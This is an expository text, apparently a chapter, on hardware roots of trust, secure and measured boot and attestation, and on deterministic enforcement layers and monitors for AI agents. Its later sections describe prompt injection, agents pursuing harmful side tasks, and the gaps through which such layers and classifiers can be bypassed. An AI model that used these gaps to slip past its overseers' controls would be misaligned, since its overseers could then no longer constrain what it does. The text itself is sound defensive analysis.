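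These proofs all assume that the processor works correctly, but anyone who suspects a fault can recheck a stored Lean proof on a different make of chip.

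## Hardware roots of trust

A verified kernel is no use if the computer starts a different one. seL4's proofs assume that the boot code in the chip has loaded the right kernel. A designer can make each piece of start-up software check the next, but nothing runs before the first piece, called a root of trust, so nothing can check it.

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body founded in 2003, writes standards for such components. Its *Trusted Platform Module Library* specification (Trusted Computing Group, 2019) defines a root of trust as a part of the system that must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". *Trust*, a book section on trusted computing, reproduces the same definition from the group's glossary.

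### What the definition concedes

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) defines a root of trust as a component that must not misbehave, because the system depends on it and nobody could tell if it did. This reverses the usual order, in which engineers test a part before relying on it. A component can be trusted in this sense without being trustworthy, so its makers still have to show that it meets the requirement. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a shorter definition of *roots of trust*: "A starting point that is implicitly trusted."

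In TCG's usage, "trust" means only that people expect a certain behaviour. The specification gives the example of a thief, whom we expect to behave like a thief. Nobody can observe whether a root is behaving properly, so the chain of technical checks ends at the root, and TCG relies on knowing how the root was made. Experts evaluate the design, and certificates state who made the chip and how strictly the evaluators examined it. The manufacturer vouches for the first code, and the specification gives the manufacturer's reputation as the reason to believe it.

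The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) requires three roots of trust. The root of trust for measurement identifies the software that starts, and normally consists of the main processor running its first instructions. The root of trust for storage keeps that information safe, and the root of trust for reporting passes it on. These two roots are usually in a trusted platform module (TPM), which is either a small separate chip or a protected mode of the main processor. If the TPM is a separate chip, the wiring between it and the processor must also be trusted.

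### Secure boot

Secure boot uses digital signatures. A manufacturer signs a program with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the program since. A phone might start like this:

1. The power comes on, and the processor runs code that the factory fixed in the chip. The chip also holds the manufacturer's public key.
2. This code reads the firmware from memory and checks its signature. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs. Otherwise the phone stops.
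3. The firmware checks the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system, in the same way.
4. The boot loader checks the operating-system kernel and starts it.

If an attacker replaces the boot loader, step 3 fails. If the attacker also replaces the firmware with a version that skips step 3, step 2 fails. To get past every check, the attacker has to change the first code or its key, steal a private key, or find a mistake in a program that the manufacturer has already signed.

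The last of these is a common problem, because a signature stays valid even after somebody discovers a flaw in the program. So secure boot also needs a list of signed programs that the machine must no longer run, or a rule against going back to old versions.

### Measured boot

Measured boot lets any software start but keeps a record of it. Before each stage hands over to the next, it computes the next stage's fingerprint, or hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the program. It sends this measurement to the TPM, which combines it with the value already in a register:

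new value = hash(old value joined to measurement)

The register resets to a fixed value when the machine restarts. Until then, software can add measurements to it but cannot set it to a chosen value.

In a toy version, each fingerprint has two digits. To hash two numbers, we write them side by side and take the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 00. The fixed code measures the firmware, the firmware measures the boot loader, and the boot loader measures the kernel. Suppose an attacker alters the boot loader, which changes its fingerprint from 26 to 27:

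| Stage and its fingerprint | Genuine software | Altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, 41 | 0041 gives 41 | 0041 gives 41 |
| Boot loader, 26 or 27 | 4126 gives 52 | 4127 gives 53 |
| Kernel, 58 | 5258 gives 20 | 5358 gives 23 |

The register ends at 23 instead of 20. The altered boot loader can't prevent this, because the firmware measured it before it ran, so the register already holds 53 when the boot loader gets control. It could load a different kernel and still send 58, but it can't remove its own fingerprint from the register.

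With the toy rule, it could repair the record by adding an invented measurement of 87, since 5387 gives 52, the value the genuine boot loader would have left. A real TPM uses a hash such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that produces a chosen result.

The first code, which measures the firmware, is the exception. If an attacker could alter it, it could send 41, 26 and 58 no matter what the machine loaded. The register would end at 20, and no later check would reveal the change. This is what TCG's definition means by undetectable misbehaviour.

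Secure boot prevents unapproved software from running, whereas measured boot only lets someone find out later that it ran. *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (Trusted Computing Group, 2007) presents this as a deliberate choice to let a machine enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it cannot misreport that state. Many computers use both.

### What attestation establishes

Attestation delivers the record to somebody else, such as a company that wants to check a laptop before letting it onto its network:

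1. The company's server sends the laptop a request that contains a new random number.
2. Software on the laptop collects the log, a list of everything that the stages measured.
3. The TPM signs the register's value together with the random number, which prevents the laptop from sending an old report again.
4. The laptop returns the signed value, the log, and certificates showing that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM.
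5. The server checks the certificates and the signature. It then applies the update rule to the log and compares the result with the signed value.

The log can be stored on an ordinary disk. If malware deletes the line for the altered boot loader, the value recalculated from the log will no longer match the TPM's register value. Malware can destroy the whole log, but then the laptop has no valid report to send. The TPM uses its signing key only on data it produced itself, so malware can't make it sign an invented register value.

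A successful attestation shows the server which software the laptop loaded, but not whether that software behaves well. If the boiler's program set a limit of 170 °C, a TPM would correctly report that the boiler had loaded that program, and it would do the same for a badly behaved AI agent. The fingerprint describes the program only as it was loaded, so if an attacker later takes over the running kernel through a programming error, the register still holds the value for the genuine kernel.

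The server therefore needs to know which fingerprints belong to good software, and every update creates new ones. TCG's specification describes the alternative of recording who signed each program. A list of trusted signers is much shorter, but good suppliers sometimes sign programs that have security flaws, so a verifier often needs both the signer and the fingerprint to recognise a program that its supplier has withdrawn.

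*What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?*, the Trusted Computing Group's introduction for the public, claims that a root of trust ensures that any software running on a device is trustworthy. The group's specification claims much less, describing the TPM as a component that lets an independent party determine whether the trusted computing base has been compromised and leaving that party to judge the software.

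### Why the first code is fixed in the chip

Many chip makers put the first code that runs at startup in read-only memory (ROM) inside the processor, where it is part of the circuits and no software can alter it. If this code were in rewritable memory, malware that took control of the machine once could change it and so control every later start. Checking it for changes would require an even earlier program.

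A draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) explains that vendors can also allow updates to a root of trust and verify each one before installing it. But then the system relies on the program that verifies the updates, and that program needs protection too.

Code in ROM cannot be changed after the factory makes the chip, so any mistakes in it are permanent. A backdoor like Thompson's would also be permanent if a corrupted compiler had added it before then.

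### The iPhone's boot code

On 27 September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the ROM code that starts an iPhone. The code kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, which let an attacker run any program. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, of the CERT Coordination Center, list Apple's A5 to A11 processors as affected. These are in every iPhone from the 4S to the X and in some iPads, watches and other devices. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) puts the total at hundreds of millions of devices.

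The assumption that Apple had removed every exploitable mistake before making the chips was false. Hatleback and colleagues knew of no practical solution except replacing the device. Apple had already corrected the flaw in its A12 and A13 processors, according to Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), but shops were still selling the iPhone 8, which had the older chip.

Other parts of the design limited the damage. The attacker needed to hold the phone, connect it to a computer and start it in a special mode. Restarting the phone undid the attacker's changes, because the ROM was unaltered and checked the next stage again. The attacker also could not read data protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, without the owner's passcode or fingerprint. Trail of Bits advised all iPhone users to choose a long passcode of letters and digits, and urged journalists,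 activists and politicians to buy a newer phone.

### Infineon's weak keys

A root of trust can also fail because the secrets it creates are too easy to guess. In October 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University reported such a flaw in security chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips generated keys for RSA, a method of encryption and signing in which the public key is the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can work out the two primes can compute the private key.

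Infineon's software saved time by choosing primes that followed a pattern, which left an attacker far fewer possibilities to try. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 140 years on one processor core. The work can be divided, so 1,000 rented cores would finish it in less than two months. An attacker could also recognise a weak key from its public half alone.

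The flawed software was in TPMs, smart cards and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Researchers confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought the true number could be a hundred or even a thousand times higher.

Some of the affected chips had passed formal security evaluations, which TCG relies on as evidence because it can't rely on detection. The assumption that a certified chip would generate sound keys was wrong. Unlike Apple's customers, many owners could keep their hardware. Computer makers released firmware updates for TPMs, and Estonia suspended the affected certificates and let cardholders switch to a different type of key.

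### Attacks on protected memory

Some Intel and AMD server processors can encrypt a program's memory so that even the server's operator cannot read it. The processor then signs an attestation that the program is running under this protection. Customers can use the feature to process confidential data on a cloud provider's machines.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on this protection: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM's interposer cost about $50. The memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. This makes it fast, but also lets someone watching the wires recognise repeated values.

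WireTap and TEE.fail used this weakness to extract the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could run a program without protection and sign a report that it was protected. A customer who checked the report would find a valid signature. An attack on one server could therefore mislead customers anywhere until the manufacturer revoked the key.

The protection had depended on no attacker reaching the memory wiring. Intel and AMD responded that the feature is not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for a company with its own locked server room, but it is harder to defend when customers use the feature because they don't want to trust the operator, who can physically reach the servers. The number of servers at risk is unknown because it depends on who has access to them.

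An attacker can also use an interposer to attack the wiring of a separate TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *Resource Archives* show that the group released draft guidance against such attacks for public review in June 2026.

### Detection and recovery under SP 800-193

One response to these failures is to expect that some protections will break and to prepare a repair. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018) take this approach. They cover attacks that could leave a computer permanently unable to start, and recommend protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and recovering from them.

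Suppose an attacker gets past the update check and overwrites a server's firmware. At the next start, a small program computes the firmware's hash, finds that it is wrong and does not run the firmware. A recovery program copies a good version from a separate memory chip, and the server starts normally. The recovery program should not restore an old version with known flaws, so Regenscheid's draft describes version checks and suggests that going back to an earlier version might require someone to be physically present.

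The draft distinguishes three levels. A "protected" machine resists unauthorised changes but may be unable to repair itself. A "recoverable" one can detect and repair damage. A "resilient" one can resist unauthorised changes as well as detect and repair damage. A machine reaches a level only if every device it needs to start and work properly meets that level. This is demanding because a computer can contain tens or even hundreds of small processors with their own firmware, including some in its fans. A device too simple to check itself can rely on another device that meets the guidelines.

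With these measures, a device can recover from a successful attack on its firmware. The programs that detect and repair the damage still need roots of trust, which the draft defines in almost the same words as TCG, as components whose misbehaviour cannot be detected. The draft makes the vendor responsible for their trustworthiness. The measures in SP 800-193 would not have repaired the iPhone's ROM, but they reduce the amount of code that has to be right the first time.

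### Open designs

Manufacturers have traditionally kept their root-of-trust designs secret, so outsiders have had little chance to examine them. OpenTitan, which Google and the non-profit company lowRISC launched in 2019, publishes the circuit designs and software for a complete security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is an open design for a block that manufacturers can build into data-centre processors, where it measures the first firmware and signs attestations. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* sets out an open specification, based on SP 800-193, for protecting a machine's firmware.

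Publishing a design gives researchers a chance to find mistakes before manufacturing makes them permanent. OpenTitan also keeps the permanent part small. Its ROM verifies a second stage that does much of the start-up work, and the manufacturer can fix mistakes in that stage by releasing a new signed version.

Publishing a chip's design doesn't guarantee that anyone has examined it carefully, and a buyer can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches the published circuits. Wheeler's double-compiling can compare two files bit by bit, but no comparably easy test exists for a chip, so the buyer still has to trust the factory.

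### Replacing the keys

An attacker may steal the private key that signs firmware, so Regenscheid's draft calls for a way to recover from a compromised key. If the matching public key is permanently fixed in the chip, the owner can't replace it. Secure Boot on PCs instead stores its keys in memory that authorised updates can change.

A PC's firmware holds a list of keys whose signatures it accepts and a list of programs it must refuse. Changing either list requires a signature from a "key exchange key" (KEK). Changing the KEK requires a signature from the platform key, which normally belongs to the PC's manufacturer.

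The top of this hierarchy can fail too. In 2024, the security company Binarly found that manufacturers had sold hundreds of PC models with a test platform key labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The key's private half had leaked, so an attacker could use it to approve malicious keys.

The hierarchy was tested on a large scale in 2026, when Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates expired. A certificate is a signed statement of a public key's owner and expiry date. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio (2025), the expiry affected other operating systems that rely on these certificates and all Windows systems released since 2012 except the Copilot+ PCs of 2025.

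| Certificate from 2011 | What its key signs | Expiry in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | Changes to the two lists | 24 June |
| Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA | Boot software from other companies | 27 June |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | The Windows boot loader | 19 October |

The new certificates date from 2023. Most PCs received them automatically with their monthly updates, but Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* reports that some needed a firmware update from their manufacturer first. Microsoft proceeded cautiously because a failed change to these keys could prevent a PC from starting. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates* (2026) explains that a PC received the new certificates only after there were enough signs that the update would succeed. On 24 June, the day the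 first certificate expired, Microsoft's *Best practices for deploying Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026) reported that many organisations had finished and urged the others to continue.

PCs that missed the change kept working because PC firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a boot program, so programs with old signatures still run. On 19 October, when the last certificate expired, Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026) predicted that most PCs would keep starting as usual. Five days later, Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) confirmed that PCs without the new certificates were still starting.

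Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears* explains that Microsoft can no longer use the expired KEK certificate to sign additions to the list of forbidden programs. A PC without the replacement certificate may therefore keep accepting boot software after Microsoft has forbidden it. BlackLotus, malware that the security company ESET described in 2023, exploited this kind of gap. It got past Secure Boot by installing an old Windows boot loader that had a known flaw but still had a valid signature and was not yet on the list.

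Keeping old PCs running was probably the right choice, since the alternative could have disabled millions of them in one day. But it means that a PC can lose part of its protection without its owner noticing, like the boiler with a welded relay. Pogorelec (2026), in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027*, reports that Microsoft will next replace the certificates for Windows Update, during 2027, and that PCs that aren't ready could stop receiving security fixes altogether.

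## Enforcement layers built around AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or an email account, that let it act for a user. It may do harm because its training went wrong or because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document the model reads. Nobody knows how to verify a large language model the way the seL4 team verified its kernel, so many designers leave the model outside the trusted computing base. They treat the model's output as a proposal and have a small deterministic program check it before the agent acts.

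*Containment Verification* (2026) proves that the program around an AI model carries out only the actions the policy permits. The proof treats the model as a function that may return any action, so it holds even if an attacker controls the model completely, as long as the agent has no other route to the outside world.

### One request through Tether

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of this kind for agents that type commands into a Linux computer. In the paper's example, an agent may read a company's inventory file and upload status reports to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the company. Each file is labeled Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. The inventory is Sensitive and the report is Public.

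The text of a command doesn't reveal everything it will do, because a short line can start a long script. Tether therefore runs the command before deciding whether to keep the results. Suppose the agent proposes to copy the inventory into the report:

1. Tether runs the command in a temporary layer on top of the real files. Changes stay in that layer, and a local proxy holds back any network request.
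2. A tracing program records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating-system kernel. This command reads the inventory and writes to the report.
3. Tether translates the calls into abstract actions, of which there are 11 kinds. Here the result is copy(inventory, report).
4. The policy engine checks the action. No rule forbids this copy, so the engine approves it and changes the report's label to Sensitive.
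5. Tether applies the changes to the real files.

Next the agent proposes to upload the report. The proxy holds the request, and Tether translates it into an upload from the report to GitHub. The policy allows only Public files to go there, so the engine refuses and Tether drops the request. The engine would have approved the same command before the copy, whereas a fixed list of permitted commands would have had to allow it in both cases or block it in both.

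Tether also keeps a label T for the agent's working memory and updates it whenever the agent reads a file:

new T = T ⊔ label of the file

The symbol ⊔ means the stricter of the two labels. If the agent displays the inventory on its screen, T rises from Public to Sensitive. A fuller version of the upload rule also checks T, so from then on the agent cannot upload anything to GitHub. Copying a file leaves T unchanged, because the contents never reach the model.

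System calls show that a script read one file and wrote another, but not whether the written data came from the first file. Tether treats the data as if it did, which sometimes blocks harmless work but avoids missing a transfer.

The policy engine is written in Lean, and Lean has checked several proofs about it, including one that adding a permissive rule can never override a rule that denies an action. Sistla and colleagues also proved seven properties of the policy they used in their tests, for sequences of actions of any length. One is that an agent that starts without Secret data never receives any.

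No proof covers the translation from system calls to abstract actions. If Tether failed to recognise one way of copying a file, the report would keep its Public label and the engine, working correctly, would approve the upload. The researchers tested the translation by fuzzing. They generated random chains of file operations and worked out the right labels directly, then carried out the same operations through randomly chosen Linux mechanisms and compared the results.

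### What the designs trust

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) avoids the translation problem by accepting only structured requests such as Send(body, recipient). In the paper's example, an agent has to send the public part of a report to Alice once. The application supplies both a tool that extracts the public fields and a directory that holds Alice's address. When the agent proposes to send the email, a core written in Lean checks where the body and the address came from and whether any sends remain. The core counts the send before calling the mail program, so a failed attempt also uses up the allowance.

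Such allowances make policies hard to change safely. Suppose a task may delete B once and A once, and the core searches the permissions in that order. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B. The agent could instead delete A twice, which nobody intended. Agenra checks whether a revision stops any legitimate sequence of calls from working. On 51 test revisions, it approved all 21 that kept every such sequence working and none of the 30 that broke one.

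*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes Trinity, a design that separates the agent into a planner and a worker. The planner reads untrusted documents and proposes actions from a fixed list. A policy checker decides which actions to approve, and the worker, which never sees the raw documents, carries those out. Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem that no output of the model can cause a forbidden action, provided that the checker is correctly implemented and sees every action. They leave it to future builders to establish that the checker is correctly implemented.

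Software in this field may be called "verified" without a machine-checked proof. Zhang (2026) says in *Right to History* that PunkGo, a system that checks and records agents' actions, relies on a verified kernel. But the evidence for PunkGo is written proof sketches and tests, and Zhang lists machine-checked verification as future work.

| System | Software its designers trust | What a machine has proved |
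|---|---|---|
| Tether | The Linux kernel, the tracer, the temporary file layer, the network proxy, the translation into actions, Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime | Properties of the policy engine and of one policy |
| Agenra | Python code that translates policies and passes on calls, the tools, content scanners, Lean's compiler and runtime | Properties of the core that checks each call |
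| Trinity | Request parser, policy engine, data labeller and flow checker, tool adapters, audit log | Nothing |
| PunkGo | Event log, budget ledger, boundary checker, payload validator, audit prover | Nothing |

Even in Tether and Agenra, parts of the system outside the verified code could also let a forbidden action through. In Tether, these parts include the whole Linux kernel, which is far larger than the GCOS system that James Anderson's panel considered too big to analyse.

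### The reference-monitor audit

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, applied the reference monitor's three requirements, that it is always invoked, tamper-proof and verifiable, to eleven kinds of defence for agents:

| Kind of defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt, marks around untrusted text | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions or separate them from data | Partly | No | No |
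| Checks on tool calls, information-flow control, limits on tool permissions, proactive monitoring | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Constraint languages, formal policy engines, host sandboxes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule in the prompt, such as "never email customer data", fails all three. The model may not follow it. Text in a document can override it, because the model receives the rule in the same stream of text as the documents the rule is supposed to control. And the rule relies on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect.

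Bhattarai and Vu explain the second failure by comparing language models with databases. A well-designed program sends a database its command and the user's data through separate channels, so the data can't turn into a command. A language model receives everything as one sequence, including the markers that separate the system's text from the user's. Better training can make attacks rarer, but it can't give the text an unforgeable record of where it came from. Their argument shows that some attack can succeed, but it doesn't show that attacks succeed often.

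A check outside the model works only on the routes it covers, and it also needs protection from the agent's own code. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that even leading governance tools, including one from Microsoft, run in the same process as the agent they govern.

The audit by Li and colleagues gave full marks for verifiability if somebody can check the policy in advance. That is a lower standard than James Anderson's, which requires complete analysis of the mechanism itself. A sandbox that depends on Linux meets the audit's standard but would not meet Anderson's.

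### Security, false alarms and speed

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two collections of coding tasks. In some runs, the agent pursued a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a second language model reviews each command.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
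| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, normal settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. The researchers refined the policy by testing it on runs from the same benchmarks, so a new set of tasks might produce a lower score. Among the runs outside that scope, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required somebody to judge the content the agent wrote, which can't be done with rules about files and networks.

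Most of the 74 false alarms concerned unrequested edits to protected files. Another 17 came from commands such as a full-disk search, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents.

A 4.7% false alarm rate can be a serious burden because real attacks are rare. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, Tether would stop that run and about 470 harmless ones. The replays don't measure how many tasks an agent would still complete if it could try another way after a refusal.

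Sistla and colleagues give no figure for overhead, but report that the tracing program slowed their experiments and recommend a faster one. PunkGo, which does less work per action, had a median delay under 1.3 milliseconds and handled about 400 actions per second. Bhattarai and Vu measured nothing, but set targets of a median authorisation delay under 50 milliseconds, a false-block rate under 5% and a drop in task success of less than 10%.

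### Attested agents

A customer who rents an agent in the cloud can't see whether an enforcement layer is running, or even which model is answering. Attestation can help. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs agents on processors and graphics chips with encrypted memory. Omega computes fingerprints of the agent's program, the model, the prompts and any adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour), and combines them in a signed report into one identity for the agent.

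Omega measures the fixed parts once and adds only those that change, because measuring everything for each action would be slow. It also runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine, since each new machine takes about 18 seconds to start. A supervisor at a higher privilege level checks and logs the agents' calls to tools and to each other. Bodea and colleagues report that Omega matches the performance of systems without this protection.

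The trusted computing base includes the chips and Omega's runtime system. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks, the kind that broke such chips' protection in 2025. They also assume that a component behaves according to its measurement, or fingerprint, once Omega has validated it. This assumption gives little assurance about a language model, because the model's fingerprint, like that of any attested software, doesn't show how the model will behave.

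Attestation helps against a provider who quietly substitutes a cheaper model or leaves out a safety check. For the second case, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) proposes a way for users to confirm that a publicly known guardrail ran on a response, without the developer having to reveal the rest of the agent.

### A permitted email that does harm

Suppose a doctor tells an agent to email Ms Okafor that she should keep taking her heart tablets. The agent mixes up two patients' notes and writes that she should stop. The practice's enforcement layer confirms that the address is the one in Ms Okafor's file, that the text contains no other patient's data, and that the agent has sent her nothing else today. The layer then sends the email, with all its components working as specified.

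The layer can check who may send what kind of data to whom, but it cannot distinguish "keep" from "stop" because both have the same sender, recipient and label. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge this by distinguishing authorisation from overall safety, and they note that Trinity does not prevent an authorised sender from sending harmful email.

The practice could close this particular gap by replacing free text with a form that has one field for the drug and another for "continue" or "stop", and checking both against the prescription database. But the agent could not then answer an unusual question in its own words, and the database might be wrong. The new rule also would not stop an email that gave the wrong date for an operation. This is the specification gap again, and it is much wider when an agent writes free text. Shivakumar and colleagues state that their layer cannot infer a missing rule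 from the user's intent.

The doctor could also approve each email. Agenra can limit an approval to a single use for one exact message, so the agent can't change the text afterwards. But it checks only that an approval exists. If the doctor approves forty emails a day without reading them, Ms Okafor still stops taking her tablets. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are similarly explicit in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that their scheme for releasing high-risk actions doesn't establish whether the recorded intent matches what the person wanted or whether the evidence supplied is true.

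Mathematics also limits guardrails that decide whether a program may run. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour and allow all the others, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. A guardrail can still be useful if it blocks every dangerous program along with some harmless ones, which is the choice Tether makes. The theorem has little to do with Ms Okafor's email, where the program is simple and the difficulty is defining harm.

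### Adding a learned classifier

A language model could read the email and judge whether it matches the doctor's request. Sistla and colleagues suggest pairing Tether with such classifiers to catch attacks that its rules can't express, and say the guarantees would then hold "modulo the classifier's correctness". The effect of that condition depends on what the classifier is allowed to do.

If the classifier can only block emails that the rules would permit, the existing guarantees survive. Even if it fails completely, the agent still can't send the inventory to GitHub, because the rules check that separately. But the classifier is the only protection for the new policy, that patients receive no harmful advice, so it belongs to the trusted computing base for that policy. Its error rate sets the level of safety, and proving more theorems about the policy engine would not change that rate. If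 100 of 100,000 emails are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it lets 10 harmful emails through and blocks 999 good ones.

If the classifier's answer can also permit something, the older guarantees depend on it as well. For example, if it assigns the labels and mistakenly marks the inventory Public, the policy engine approves the upload, and the engine's proof remains valid. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) place learned classifiers outside the trusted computing base, although they accept that some policy decisions may depend on them. By the usual definition, though, a classifier is inside the trusted computing base if its mistake can break the policy.

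Such a classifier also reads text that an attacker may have written, so a 90% success rate measured on ordinary mistakes may not hold against someone who writes text to fool the classifier.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Checking an action's consequences, as well as whether it is permitted, would address the email problem more directly. David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) summarises the framework as a combination of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In one version, the verifier is a gatekeeper that allows an AI system's action only with a proof that, according to the world model, the action meets the specification.

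For the boiler, the world model might limit warming to 1 °C per second while the gas is on. The specification requires the water to stay below 95 °C. At 70 °C, an AI controller proposes to leave the gas on for 20 seconds. Under the model, the water would reach at most 90 °C, so the gatekeeper accepts the plan. It would reject a plan for 30 seconds, because the water could reach 100 °C. The arrangement resembles Simplex, but the gatekeeper can check any plan that its world model covers.

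If the tank is half empty, the water may warm by 2 °C per second. The plan the gatekeeper accepted would then heat the water to 110 °C, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Andrew Dickson's main criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) was that proofs concern models, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to build a model from. The gravest threats from AI, such as engineered diseases, involve some of the most complex systems. Even a perfect model would need more precise measurements of the starting conditions than anyone can make. Dickson also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles in time to help.

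One reply is to model much less of the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* applies the framework to agents that act through tools and covers only the quantities a particular agreement needs. To enforce a spending limit of £500, a gatekeeper needs to model payments and the account balance, but not the economy or the agent's reasoning. It still has to account for every relevant change during execution, including outside changes such as someone else's payment from the same account.

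Another reply is to allow for error in the model. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets out plans for modelling languages that can express uncertainty, including kinds that nobody can assign a probability to. Monitors would also check whether observations still fit the model while the system runs. In the boiler example, a rise of 2 °C in one second would reveal the mistake in time to shut off the gas.

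These replies work well for systems with a safe state and a few measurable quantities. They don't answer Dickson's hardest cases, because a monitor that detects an unexpected disease after the disease has been released does so too late.

The largest test of the idea so far is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Dalrymple started it, and Ammann, one of the 16 co-authors, now directs it. It originally aimed to demonstrate AI systems working under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only behind gatekeepers. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to tools for writing and checking proofs.

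It also dropped a planned second phase on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, its applied work now focuses mainly on cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects, including one on containing AI agents. The method suits software better than biology because much of what must be modelled is itself code. The change is therefore consistent with Dickson's objections, but ARIA's stated reason is that AI advanced faster than expected.

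Ammann expects people's trust to shift mainly to specifications and assumptions as AI systems write more of the proofs. The programme is funding tools to help people examine those specifications and assumptions.

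## AI systems that monitor themselves

An enforcement layer outside the model could not detect that the email to Ms Okafor contained "stop" where the doctor had meant "keep". A language model might detect the error, which is a reason to have AI systems check their own work. But the part of the system that does the checking also needs to be checked, and so does whatever checks it. Programmers faced this regress in the early 1980s, in a form they could solve exactly.

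### An endless tower run by a finite program

An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions. The two are usually written in different languages. For example, a Lisp program may run on an interpreter in machine code, which runs on microcode inside the processor, and the chain ends there. Brian Smith's 3-Lisp, a dialect of Lisp from 1982, has an interpreter written in 3-Lisp. That interpreter runs on another copy of itself, and so on without end.

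Des Rivières and Smith (1984), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, number the levels in 3-Lisp. The user's program is at level 0, the interpreter that runs it is at level 1, and a second copy of the interpreter, which runs the first, is at level 2. A program can act on the level above it through a reflective procedure, which runs as part of the interpreter. The interpreter passes this procedure the expressions in the call, the current values of the variables, and a record of what the computation still has to do. With these, a programmer can write a debugger or a new kind of loop in ordinary 3-Lisp.

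A reflective procedure named QUIT, for example, ignores the record of remaining work and returns the word DONE. If a user types it at the level 1 prompt, the level 1 interpreter ends and the level 2 prompt appears, as if level 2 had been running all along. Typing it again brings up level 3.

No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but nearly all of them would have nothing new to do. Des Rivières and Smith call a level "boring" if it processes only the interpreter's own standard code. They define a program's degree of introspection, D, as the smallest number m for which every level above m is boring:

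- A program that adds two numbers has D = 1. Level 1 processes the user's code, while level 2 processes only the standard interpreter.
- A program that calls QUIT has D = 2. QUIT runs as part of level 1, so level 2 has to process something the user wrote.

An ordinary program, G, can run anything with D = 1. It copes with higher degrees by changing levels:

1. G runs the user's program directly.
2. When it meets a reflective procedure, G works out what state the level 1 interpreter would be in if it had been running from the start. It creates that state and runs the interpreter, which now runs the user's program.
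3. If the code at level 1 calls a reflective procedure of its own, G moves up again.
4. When a level becomes boring, G absorbs its state and moves back down.

Moving down keeps the system fast. If each interpreter made a program 100 times slower, two unnecessary levels would make it 10,000 times slower. But a user may have left code at a higher level that takes effect only later, so G must be able to return there. A program with no finite D never finishes, like a procedure that calls itself forever.

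Stopping is justified here because the missing levels wouldn't change the computation. Adding another interpreter only raises the degree of introspection that the system can handle. This is about as good as an argument for ending a regress can be, but it doesn't establish that the interpreter is right. The tower gives a program access to its own workings but doesn't check them. If the interpreter looked up variables incorrectly, every copy would do the same, and an infinite tower would give the same wrong answer as G.

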